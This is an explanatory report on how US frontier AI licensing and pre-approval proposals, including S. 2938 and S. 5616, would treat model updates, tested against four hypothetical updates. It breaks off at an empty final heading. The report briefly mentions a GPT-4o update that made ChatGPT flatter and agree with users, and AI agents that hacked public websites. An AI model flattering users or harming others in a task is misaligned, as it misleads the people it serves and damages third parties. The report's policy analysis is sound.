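# How frontier AI licensing and pre-approval proposals treat model updates

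## Licensing, pre-approval and models that change after release

Frontier AI licensing proposals would require a company to get government permission before releasing, or in some versions before training, a highly capable AI model. Under pre-approval, a regulator examines evidence about a particular model and then allows or refuses its release. Medicines and passenger aircraft are approved this way, but AI models change more after release. Within weeks of launch, a developer may retrain a model, loosen or tighten its safety filters, or connect it to new tools. Most licensing proposals barely address whether permission for the old version covers the new one.

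### What counts as a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a detailed design for a US approval regime, uses a similar definition and puts the cost of training that year's most capable models at over $100 million.

"Near the highest capability" is too vague for a statute, so legislators have mostly used the computing power spent on training, measured in arithmetic operations. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares the main attempts. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations for its reporting duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" above 10²⁵ operations and lets the European Commission designate others. California's SB 1047,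 which the governor vetoed in 2024, combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a training cost above $100 million.

SB 1047 also covered fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, which usually takes far less computing power than the original training. A fine-tuned version of a covered model became a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. A small corrective fine-tune would fall far below these thresholds, though heavy retraining might meet them.

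Compute thresholds are practical because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts and know early whether the law applies. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The executive order's broader definition instead covered models that "could be easily modified" to perform dangerous tasks, regardless of any safeguards that came with them. Under that approach, changing the safeguards never changes a model's legal status, even if it greatly changes what the public can do with the model.

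### How a model is built, and what can change afterwards

To train a frontier model, the developer first feeds text and other data through a neural network in a long run that adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Further rounds teach the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse dangerous requests. Deployment means giving people outside the company access, either through an app, through an application programming interface (API) that lets other companies' software send requests to the model, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. A model behind an app or an API stays on servers that the developer controls, and the developer can alter it for every user at once. If the weights are published, anyone can fine-tune a copy, and the developer cannot recall or correct the copies people have already downloaded.

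An update is any change to a deployed model or to the system around it. The most obvious example is new weights, which usually but not always come with a new version number. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) includes a model name, chat-latest, that points to a model in use in ChatGPT at the time. According to the changelog's entries, OpenAI introduced the name on 5 May 2026 and had changed the model behind it four times by 7 October. After each change, software that requests chat-latest gets a different model under the same name.

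A model's safeguards include refusals trained into its weights, as well as classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that can decline a request, and offers Claude Mythos 5 without them to a restricted group of organisations. Removing classifiers can change what users get out of a model without any retraining.

Developers can also change a released model's behavior by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions placed at the start of every conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company periodically revises the prompts for its own apps, but these revisions do not apply to the API, so the same model can behave differently in the apps and through the API. OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt on 22 January 2026 to make the model more conversational, according to its *Model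 Release Notes* (2026).

Tools let a model do more than produce text. In August 2026 Anthropic launched a tool for operating a web browser and made it available to five models already on sale. A model's abilities also depend on how much computing power it uses when it runs, because current models work through hard problems in intermediate "thinking" text and tend to do better with more of it. Developers set the amount. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking and mistakenly reduced the separate "Extended" setting too. It restored that setting on 4 February. Even under a duty to report changes, OpenAI could not have reported the mistaken reduction until someone at the company noticed it.

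Small changes can also have unintended effects. In June 2025 OpenAI deployed a new version of its o4-mini model that was meant to improve the length of the model's answers. It withdrew the version less than a week later, after automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags. OpenAI gave no figures, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the problem was. Still, the update's purpose was a poor guide to its effects, and OpenAI could reverse the change quickly, which makers of physical products can rarely do.

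### Licences, approvals and permits to train

Licensing entered mainstream US debate on 16 May 2023, at a hearing of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested "licensing and testing requirements for development and release" of models above a capability threshold (The Washington Times, 2023). His prepared proposals were looser, calling for licensing or registration, with internal and external testing before release (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, preferred a review modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under it, according to the law firm Pillsbury's summary, a developer would have to make a safety case and prove that benefits outweigh harms. Senator Lindsey Graham wanted an agency with sole power to issue and revoke licences. Salvador's other examples of early support for approval include Anthropic's chief executive,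 Dario Amodei, and a framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published that September. By the time of his Senate testimony in May 2025, which Fortune (2025) called "worlds away" from that of 2023, Altman's advice was to keep doing what had worked.

These people were describing different permissions, which treat model updates differently. A developer licence belongs to a company and lasts while the company meets set conditions, such as security standards or regular testing. The company needs no new permission for an update unless those conditions mention updates. A model approval covers one model, based on evidence about that model, so every update raises the question of whether the approval still applies. A regulator decides whether to grant a training permit before the training run begins, based on the developer's plans and forecasts, so an update that involves no training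 doesn't need one.

Proposals often combine licensing and pre-approval. In Salvador's design, which borrows from aircraft certification, a developer first needs an authorisation that fixes the training timeline, the expected growth in capability and the security measures. During training, the regulator draws up a list of requirements, and the developer plans experiments to meet each one. The developer can release the finished model only if it satisfies the whole list. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal risks, Mark and Scher (2025) treat training, the publication of weights and API access as three separate points when a government could require approval. They compare this with nuclear power, where a company needs both a construction permit and an operating licence.

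Updates cause the most trouble for model approval, because it relies on test results that describe only the version tested. A tablet sold five years after its trials is meant to be chemically the same as the one tested, but an AI model can change within days of release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later, it fixed a fault in how both models processed images, which improved their results on visual tasks, including operating a computer. It advised customers who relied on images to rerun their evaluations. A regulator that had approved the models on the original results would have needed to do the same. Requiring approval for every such change would delay urgent safety repairs, but requiring none would let a developer win approval for a cautious model and then substantially change its behaviour.

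### How often developers release new versions

Dated version histories show roughly how often new versions come out. The table draws on Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) and OpenAI's changelog. The November date for OpenAI comes from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the company's notices. The OpenAI column leaves out chat-only versions and models specialised for coding, voice, images, biology or security.

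| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 (5th), Sonnet 4.6 (17th) | |
| March | | GPT-5.4 (5th), GPT-5.4 mini and nano (17th) |
| April | Mythos Preview, by invitation (7th), Opus 4.7 (16th) | GPT-5.5 (24th) |
| May | Opus 4.8 (28th) | |
| June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (9th), Sonnet 5 (30th) | |
| July | Opus 5 (24th) | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (9th) |
| September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1st), Opus 5.5 (22nd), Sonnet 5.5 (28th) | GPT-6 Astra (3rd), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22nd), GPT-6.1 Sol (29th) |
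| October | Haiku 5.5 (7th) | GPT-6.1 Terra (26th) |
| November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9th) | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17th) |

Anthropic launched models on 13 dates in 277 days, an average of 23 days apart. OpenAI launched models on nine dates in 257 days, an average of 32 days apart. Salvador recounts that in 1962 US law gave the FDA 180 days to reject a new drug. A review of that length starting with Opus 4.6 on 5 February would have ended on 4 August. By then Anthropic had launched Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

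The comparison is a little unfair, because a developer that had to wait for each approval would probably bundle its changes into fewer and larger releases. But launches are only some of the changes developers make. From 22 to 29 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna, fixed their image processing, released GPT-6.1 Sol and gave agents built on its platform a hosted browser. Many other entries concern billing, passwords or speed. In February, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster and stated that the weights were unchanged. No regulator would want to review all of these changes, and version numbers are little help in deciding which ones to review. GPT-6.1 Sol came out a week after GPT-6 Sol, and an outsider cannot tell from the launch notices which versions use a newly trained base model and which use an old one with further training.

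### Four test updates

This section uses four hypothetical updates to compare how legal regimes would treat changes to a model that a developer already has permission to offer.

- Update A is a safety repair. Users have found a phrasing that gets round the model's safeguards, and the developer fine-tunes the model to close that route. Every day of delay leaves it open.
- Update B is a point release, a new public version built on the existing base model. The developer has retrained the model for coding, and it now also scores higher on hacking tests, which measure how well a model finds and exploits flaws in software.
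- Update C is new tool access. The weights stay exactly as they were, but the model can now operate a web browser and run programs, and so carry out steps it could previously only describe.
- Update D is a series of thirty small fine-tunes over a year. Each is trivial alone. Together they shift the model's behaviour, so that it goes along with some requests that the original version refused.

A rule triggered by any change to the weights would cover the repair in A as well as the more capable model in B, but would miss C. A rule that compares each version only with the one before it would miss D. If each of the thirty fine-tunes in D takes 10²⁴ operations, the total is 3 × 10²⁵, exactly the fine-tuning threshold in SB 1047. Each step is only a thirtieth of that threshold, and the bill's definition had no express rule for adding successive steps together.

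Legislators have seven broad responses to choose from, and can mix them:

- Standing licence: the developer updates freely while it meets the conditions of its licence.
- Fresh approval: each changed model goes back to the regulator as if it were new.
- Graded supplements: the developer applies to amend the original approval, and riskier changes get a deeper review.
- Materiality test: a rule decides whether a change is large or risky enough to need new review.
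- Notification duty: the developer tells the regulator about a change without having to wait for approval.
- Pre-agreed change class: the regulator approves a described kind of change in advance, with the tests it must pass.
- Delegated approval: a company unit or a licensed outside body makes some of the decisions under the regulator's supervision.

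## Licences held by the developer

A developer licence lets a company update its models without the regulator reviewing each update. The regulator instead audits the company's records and procedures at intervals or after something has gone wrong. If a company handles updates carelessly, the regulator learns of it from an audit or an accident, and can then fine the company or suspend its licence.

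The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that two House members released in June 2026, would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Its duties fall on large developers, which would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, Law360 reported. At their 2026 pace, Anthropic would launch new models about eight times between audits and OpenAI five or six times, not counting smaller changes. An auditor could check whether the company had followed its own procedures each time, but by then a faulty update might have been in use for months.

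### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, which Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published in September 2023, is a short outline for a law, with five sentences on licensing. It would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models (its example is GPT-4) or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, companies would have to register information about their models and maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. The oversight body could audit "companies seeking licenses".

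None of the five sentences deals with updates, so their treatment has to be inferred from the wording. The licence depends on developers "maintaining" the four programmes, so a company that let one lapse after applying would be in breach. As long as it kept them all running, it could release new versions without going back to the regulator. The choice of programmes also suggests that the licence applies to the developer rather than to each model, because only an organisation can run an incident-reporting programme.

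Of the licence conditions, pre-deployment testing comes closest to covering updates, but the framework doesn't specify what must be tested. A company could thoroughly test every newly named model, release fine-tunes and system prompt changes untested, and still have a testing programme. A bill could close this gap by requiring some testing before any change reaches users, and more for bigger changes.

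A registration entry goes out of date when the developer retrains the model, and the framework does not require the developer to amend it. If OpenAI had registered chat-latest when it introduced the name in May 2026, by October the entry would have described a model that customers could no longer reach under that name. The framework would also require developers to tell users about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, but it has no rule about keeping that information current.

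The audit power covers "companies seeking licenses", which, read literally, means only applicants, though the senators may have meant every company under the regime. Audits matter most for companies that already hold a licence, because nobody reviews their updates. If licences expired after a year or two, holders would have to apply again and could then be audited, but the framework sets no term.

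Readers of Hawley and Blumenthal's framework also disagreed about whether it would license models or companies. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) welcomed licences for "advanced general-purpose AI models like GPT-4" and suggested a fast track for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, which makes sense only if the regulator decides model by model. Lawyers at Covington, on the blog Inside Privacy, and at Crowell & Moring, on Conventus Law, described companies registering and seeking licences. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also wrote of licensing firms, and pointed out that legislators would first need to define what they meant by safety, responsibility and harm.

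The outline's wording fits a licence held by the company better than a licence for each model, because companies register, developers maintain the programmes and the oversight body audits companies. But the outline is so short that it could have become a bill for either kind of licence, and a licence for each model would again raise the question of when an update needs a new one. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy. The evaluation bill that he and Hawley introduced in 2025 contains no licence, though it also puts the main duty on the company.

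### S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI within the Department of Energy. Developers would have to participate in the programme and give the Energy Secretary materials on request, which could include code, training data, weights and details of how they trained the system. The bill would bar any person from deploying an advanced AI system "unless that person is in compliance" with these requirements.

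The bill works much like a developer licence because its condition for deployment applies to "that person". A developer that meets its duties may deploy any version of any model, but one that refused to hand over the weights of one model could not lawfully deploy any advanced system, not even a safety repair to a different model. If the condition were instead "unless that system has completed evaluation", every update would raise the question of whether the changed system was still the evaluated one.

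The bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in President Biden's executive order. The Secretary may propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. The bill has no rule for counting the computing power used to train an updated model. The natural reading is that the base model's training counts towards the total, since the fine-tuned model is built on it. On that reading, every retrained version of an advanced system is also an advanced system, however small the fine-tune.

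On that reading, fine-tuning can also bring a model under the law. Suppose the base model took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and the developer then applied the thirty fine-tunes of Update D at 10²⁴ operations each. The total would be exactly 10²⁶ after twenty fine-tunes and would exceed the threshold with the twenty-first. A developer near the threshold would therefore need to keep a running total of operations.

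Under the bill, to "deploy" a system means to release it, sell it or "otherwise provide access" to it outside the developer's custody, which includes publishing the weights. Putting new weights behind an existing API clearly fits this definition. Leaving an old model on sale may also fit, because customers still have access. Since the definition depends on access, not novelty, the bill doesn't need a test for when a model becomes a new one.

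The Act does not count use inside the company as deployment. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a supportive commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats this as a missed opportunity and recommends adding disclosure before training and before internal use. The Secretary may have a little more scope to ask for information early than the commentary suggests, because a person becomes a covered developer by "taking steps to initiate a training run", and covered developers must answer requests whether or not they deploy anything. Developers would have no duty to volunteer the information, however.

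The bill refers to changed models only in its definition of a covered developer, which includes anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system. It does not define the phrase, although some other laws do define substantial modification. The phrase determines who has duties, not which changes need review. A company that retrains its own model is already covered because it designed and produced the model. It is unclear whether the definition covers outsiders, such as a hospital that downloads published weights and adapts them to medical notes, or a start-up that removes a model's refusals. The definition also uses the word "owns", but the bill does not say whether downloading a copy counts as owning the system.

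A developer that guessed wrong would be fined at least $1 million for each day of violation, with no maximum, or at least $365 million over a year. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* judged this enough to hurt even the largest companies. But the fine applies only to developers that fail to participate, fail to supply materials, or deploy during either failure, so a participating developer that released a dangerous update would owe nothing under this bill.

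The programme would "offer" standardised and classified testing, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a model as a skilled malicious user would. It would give developers a formal report on the risks found and recommend ways to contain them. No clause sets a score that a model must reach or gives the Secretary power to refuse a release, and developers need not wait for the report or follow its recommendations. "Participate" is not defined, so the department might argue that it means handing over each new version for testing before release. Even if a court agreed, a bad result would not stop the release.

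Some press accounts made the bill sound stricter than it is. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that a model could not reach consumers until it met "required safety criteria", and that fines would apply for each day it ran without "government clearance". Biometric Update, whose account of the clauses is otherwise careful, called the arrangement "pre-market approvals". The bill contains no safety criteria for models and no clearance procedure. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) was more accurate, reporting that developers could not deploy until they complied with the programme's requirements. The stricter accounts seem to have mistaken a duty to comply with a testing programme for a duty to pass a test.

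The sponsors' summary of the bill also differs from its text. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Hawley's office described a duty to submit product information "before deploying their new technology", and FedScoop reported it in similar terms. In the bill, the duty is to provide materials "on request". Under the press release's version, someone would have to decide whether each update was new technology. Under the bill, the department can make a standing request for the weights of every version, ask once a year, or not ask at all, so how closely the government followed updates would depend on the department's diligence and budget.

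A licensing requirement might come later. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on certification and licensing, and update it every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A separate Senate bill, S. 5616, would require approval of each model from the start.

In a September 2026 letter, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938. They argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" and cited AI agents that had hacked public websites (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November elections, and President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

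### The case for regulating companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, makes the fullest argument for focusing regulation on the company. It separates a law's trigger, which determines whom the law covers, from its substance, which is what they must do. Its sample trigger would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. S. 2938 is a hybrid by this standard, because its trigger is a model's training compute but its duties apply to the developer as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such hybrids could be a sensible intermediate step.

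One argument for a spending trigger is that compute thresholds have become a poor guide to a model's capabilities. Shortly after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that performs better when given more time to think. The much smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's compute threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding. Training compute is also getting harder to measure. A regulator would have to decide whether to include failed training runs or the computing power used to generate synthetic training data. If a model keeps learning while people use it, all the computing power used to run it might count as training.

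The argument about updates starts from the question of "what counts as a new model", since developers often make models by fine-tuning, combining or adding software to existing ones. Requiring full disclosure after every small change to the weights would be absurdly burdensome. A legal list of the technical features that make a change important would soon miss important changes, because the technology moves too fast and nobody is sure which features cause the danger.

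Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the developer report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies found in any of its models, and on the tests and precautions behind those findings. Between reports, the developer would also disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial added risk of severe harm. This duty would apply whether the company described the result as a new model, a change to an existing model or a new product built around one.

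Bank regulation is the main precedent for licensing developers. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, so much financial regulation applies to the institution rather than the product. Drug law starts from the product, because a drug does not usually become riskier through anything its maker does after it leaves the factory. A model behind an API is more like a bank's product because the developer can still change it, but the comparison is weaker for published weights.

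*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett and colleagues, 2024) argues that regulators are better placed to assess a company's practices than to write detailed rules, because developers know far more about the technology. It accepts that detailed rules might work better once adequate safety measures exist and officials can specify them. AI developers have not reached that stage for most of the risks that worry legislators, which favours auditing companies' practices for now.

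Ball and Ramakrishnan claim that nothing of legal significance in their scheme depends on telling old models from new. This is true of the regular reports, but the duty to disclose major decisions still requires the developer to judge, before release, whether a change is likely to be substantial. This judgement rightly concerns the expected effect of the change, and it covers new tools as well as new weights. Developers can forecast that effect wrongly, however, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update it had to withdraw.

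A company might split its research spending among subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion, but Ball and Ramakrishnan have a good answer to this objection. Courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and with so few firms at the frontier, the split would be obvious. They admit that they have no very good answer to the harder problem of a dangerous model in the hands of a firm too small to be covered. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) touch on the same difficulty when they note that policymakers may want different duties for a model's first developer and for others who modify it. A spending trigger would cover the first developer but usually miss a firm that fine-tunes its published weights.

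### A sound company can still ship a bad update

Licensing a developer rests on the assumption that good procedures produce safe releases. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in the spring of 2025 shows how that assumption can fail. The new version, used in ChatGPT, was sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. Willison (2025) noted that the ChatGPT version of the model had already had five major updates since its launch.

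OpenAI put the update through its review process. It later explained that its offline tests generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy. It released the update and then had to roll it back. An auditor checking for a pre-deployment testing programme would have found one, with automated tests, expert testers and a trial on real users, but the problem was what the tests measured.

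Requiring approval of each update might not have caught the problem. A regulator relying on the developer's results would have seen the same encouraging numbers, and would have needed its own test for sycophancy to do better. An outside reviewer with no stake in the launch might have taken the testers' unease more seriously. A licensing regulator could respond to the incident by requiring every developer to test all later updates for sycophancy.

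At the Senate hearing on the Blumenthal–Hawley framework in September 2023, Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, counted audits, assessments and certifications among the "half measures" that let lawmakers believe they have done enough, according to Conventus Law's summary. He thought they had some value but were insufficient without firm limits on what companies may do. His criticism applies to S. 2938, which lets a developer release a model even after receiving an alarming report about it.

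Incident reporting would at least let a regulator hear of a bad update sooner. Daniel Ho of Stanford University, quoted in Biometric Update, has urged lawmakers to pair testing before release with reports of harm afterwards. The 2023 framework includes an incident reporting programme among its licence conditions. S. 2938 has no standing system for reporting incidents, so the department might learn of a faulty update from the news.

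### The four test updates under a developer licence

The safety repair, Update A, fares best. Under the 2023 framework the company runs its own tests and releases the fix, perhaps the same day. S. 2938 adds no delay for a developer that is meeting its duties. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme a small fix would probably not count as a major decision, so the company could release it and include it in the next regular report. The risk is that a hurried repair breaks something else, which the company's tests would have to catch.

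The company decides whether to release Update B, the point release that is better at hacking. The framework's testing condition should reveal the higher scores, and a company that ignored them might breach its duty to manage risk, but the regulator would probably find out only after release. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department could request the weights, test them and send the developer a worrying report, but it could not stop the release. Ball and Ramakrishnan would require disclosure if the developer recognised the gain as substantial. But the developer had retrained the model for coding, so it might not have run the hacking tests.

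Update C, which adds the browser and other tools, is easier to handle under a developer licence than under a rule about weights, because risk management can cover whatever the company offers. Ball and Ramakrishnan include integrating an existing model into a new system in their list of major decisions. S. 2938 lets the Secretary ask for the "interface engine or other implementation" of an advanced system, which seems broad enough to include its tools. The bill would not require the developer to mention the browser until someone asked.

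The developer would release each of the thirty small fine-tunes in Update D without outside review. If they were evenly spaced, an auditor who came twice a year would find about fifteen at each visit. Whether the auditor noticed the drift would depend on which earlier version was used for comparison. Testing the current version against the one in place at the last audit would usually show half of the year's change, perhaps too little to cause concern, while testing it against the version first released would show all of it. Neither Senate text requires a developer to keep that first version, although the Energy Department could request its weights while the developer still had them.

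## Approval of each model before release

Model approval applies to one particular model, so someone has to decide whether an updated model is a new model. A developer licence can work without that decision.

A regulator could decide whether an updated model counts as new by comparing weights. It would record a digital fingerprint of the approved file, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes, and treat any file with a different fingerprint as unapproved. This is easy to check, but a tiny safety fix would count as a new model, while adding a browser tool would not. Going by product name would leave the decision to the developer, and a name like OpenAI's chat-latest can stay the same across several models. Treating everything built on one base model as a single model would require far fewer approvals, but it would let through any new ability that came from later training.

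A Senate proposal to review models one by one began as a letter in April 2024 and became a bill that December. Neither document has a rule for updates. The White House's June 2026 executive order on AI is much weaker than either, because it set up only a voluntary review before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the order expressly created no licensing or pre-clearance requirement.

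### The senators' letter of April 2024

On 16 April 2024, US senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King wrote to four colleagues who were preparing AI legislation, including Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. They wanted any law to guard against the "extreme risks" of AI being used to develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. The framework attached to their letter would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or intended for a sensitive field such as bioengineering. Developers would have to notify an oversight body before training such a model, and "undergo evaluation and obtain a license" before releasing it.

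The licence would have tiers that set how widely the developer could share the model. The senators suggested that a low-risk model might be licensed for open-source release, and a riskier one for vetted customers or limited public use.

Updates could move a model to a wider or narrower tier. A developer that had strengthened its safeguards might qualify for a wider licence and would have good reason to apply. If retraining had made a model better at hacking, it might belong in a narrower tier, but the developer would gain nothing by telling the regulator, and the framework does not require it to. Moving an open-source model to a narrower tier later would achieve little, so the regulator would have to consider at the outset how others might change the model by fine-tuning it.

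The letter was an attempt "to start a dialogue" and left much open, including who would issue the licences. It listed four candidates: an interagency committee, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency.

### S. 5616, step by step

The same four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, introduced the US Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) on 19 December 2024. That Congress ended two weeks later and the bill lapsed with it. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, headed by an Under Secretary. A model would pass through the following steps:

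1. The developer tests the model, using an evaluation that the Under Secretary has designed.
2. The developer sends the Under Secretary written notice and the results.
3. The Under Secretary "may initiate a review", and must finish any review within 90 days of accepting the notice. The review uses standard scoring guides to judge whether the developer has done enough to reduce the risks.
4. If the model still poses insufficiently mitigated risks to national security, the Under Secretary may prohibit its deployment. The developer must hear of this within five days of the end of the review, with an explanation.
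5. A developer that receives a prohibition can request a re-review, which the office must carry out within 90 days. It can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has another 90 days to confirm or change the decision.

A developer that went through all three stages could wait up to 95 days for the first decision, 95 for the re-review and 90 for the appeal, or 280 days in all.

The evaluation measures how much a model raises chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks above a baseline. The bill defines the baseline as what a person could do without access to any covered frontier model. The Under Secretary cannot require developers to use the evaluation to test for other risks, so the evaluation would not have detected the problem with the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

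Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. Failing to evaluate a model or give notice would carry a fine of up to $1 million a day. A developer that wrongly decided an update needed no notice could therefore face large fines.

### A licence becomes a power to prohibit

The letter's framework required a developer to get the regulator's approval before releasing a model, while S. 5616 allowed release unless the regulator prohibited it. The bill does not require a developer to wait during a review. Its sponsors probably expected developers to wait, since they called the procedure "pre-deployment review". The Secretary of Commerce could issue regulations on timing, which might include a minimum gap between notice and release. Without such a regulation, a developer that had finished its evaluation could send the notice and release the model on the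 same day.

A prohibition issued after a model's release would still have some effect. Like S. 2938, the bill counts providing access to a model as deploying it, so a company serving a prohibited model through an API would probably have to switch it off. If the company had published the weights, the prohibition would come too late to withdraw the copies people had already downloaded.

The change also determines who is harmed when the regulator is slow. Under a licence, a backlog delays every waiting update, including urgent repairs, whereas under a power to prohibit, updates go out before the regulator has examined them. Suppose the office had accepted a notice for GPT-6 Sol on the day OpenAI launched it, 22 September 2026. A full review could have run until 20 December, but GPT-6.1 Sol came out a week after the launch and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, so the office might have prohibited a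 model that most customers had already stopped using.

S. 5616 does not require the Under Secretary to review any model. The office must report results only if it starts a review, so a developer might never learn whether anyone read its notice. After 90 days, the bill provides no way to open a review of the same model based on later discoveries. The Under Secretary would have to wait for another notice, so it matters whether an update requires one.

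The bill also omits the letter's requirement for notice before training and its tiers. The Under Secretary can prohibit deployment or take no action, but has no express power to allow a model only for vetted customers. A developer might get a similar result by restricting access itself and citing the restriction as a safeguard when it asks for a re-review.

### The broad reading: every changed version is a new deployment

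The broad reading is based on the bill's definition of "deploy" as "an action taken by" a developer to provide access to a covered model. Putting new weights behind an existing API is an action, and it provides access to something previously unavailable. The new version is also a covered model in its own right if the computing power used to train the base model counts towards the total. Under this reading, the developer must therefore evaluate the new version and give notice.

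The contents of the evaluation support this reading. The Under Secretary must design it to assess features including the model's weights and the types of data used in training. Retraining changes the weights and may add new types of data, so the old results describe a model the public no longer uses.

The bill's definition of a developer also helps, though less than it first appears to. It includes anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model, so the drafters knew that companies work on models after the main training run. But developers have other duties under the bill, such as following cybersecurity and red-teaming standards, so the word "fine-tunes" would have a use even if no fine-tuned version needed its own evaluation.

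S. 5616 also covers companies that modify someone else's model. S. 2938 covers a person who "substantially modifies" an advanced system, but S. 5616 sets no minimum amount of fine-tuning. A start-up that downloaded a covered model, trained it on a few hundred legal documents and sold the result would be a developer, and on the broad reading it would have to run the national security evaluation first. If it instead built a browser tool around the model without changing the weights, it would probably not be a developer, even if the product were more dangerous.

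The burden on developers who update often is lighter than the 90-day limit suggests, because reviews are optional. The office could ignore notices about trivial changes, and the developer need not wait for an answer. The main burden would be the evaluation, whose design the bill leaves to the Under Secretary. A developer could run an automated test lasting a few hours on every version, but having to recruit volunteers to see whether the model helped them plan an attack would make frequent updates very slow.

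### The narrow reading: one review for each type of model

The narrow reading relies instead on the definition of a covered frontier model as "a type of artificial intelligence model" that meets certain conditions. A type of car is a design that many individual cars share, and a type of AI model could likewise include all the versions built on one base. The developer would evaluate the type and give notice once, before its first release. After that, the developer would no longer be "seeking to deploy" the model, because it would already have deployed it.

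However, "type of" may just be loose drafting. The conditions that follow describe individual models: training above 10²⁶ operations, broad capability or a design for a sensitive field, and being "accessible to users in the United States". The last condition is badly drafted. A model that nobody outside the company has used is not yet accessible, so, taken literally, the bill would not cover a model before its first release, even though approval before release is the procedure's whole purpose. A court would surely read the condition as covering models intended for American users, but wording this loose is weak evidence that the drafters chose "type" with successive versions in mind.

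The re-review clause gives the narrow reading better support. After a prohibition, the developer receives an explanation and perhaps technical feedback, and would normally improve the model before trying again. The bill calls the next review "another review of the covered frontier artificial intelligence model", which seems to imply that a model can change and still count as the same model.

Re-review cannot serve as an update procedure, though, because it is available only after a prohibition. If the office examined a model and did not prohibit it, the developer could not ask for a re-review of version two. It would have to send a new notice or, on the narrow reading, would not have to do anything.

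The readings also differ in what a prohibition would cover. If each version is a separate model, the rules are stricter about updates, but a prohibition applies to only one version. The developer could fine-tune that version slightly, evaluate it, give notice and release it as a new model. The office could prohibit the new version too, but it would have to do so again for each later one, unless a court treated the trivial change as evasion. If all versions belong to one type, the prohibition covers all of them, and even a thoroughly repaired version must stay off the market until a re-review succeeds.

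The broad reading could also discourage safety repairs. Suppose the office allowed a model's release, and the developer later found a flaw in its safeguards. The developer could keep selling the faulty version indefinitely because the review period had passed, but the repaired version would need a new evaluation and notice, and the office could then prohibit it. Officials would be foolish to prohibit a model safer than the one it replaced, but a developer might still delay the repair for fear that they would.

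### Which reading is more convincing

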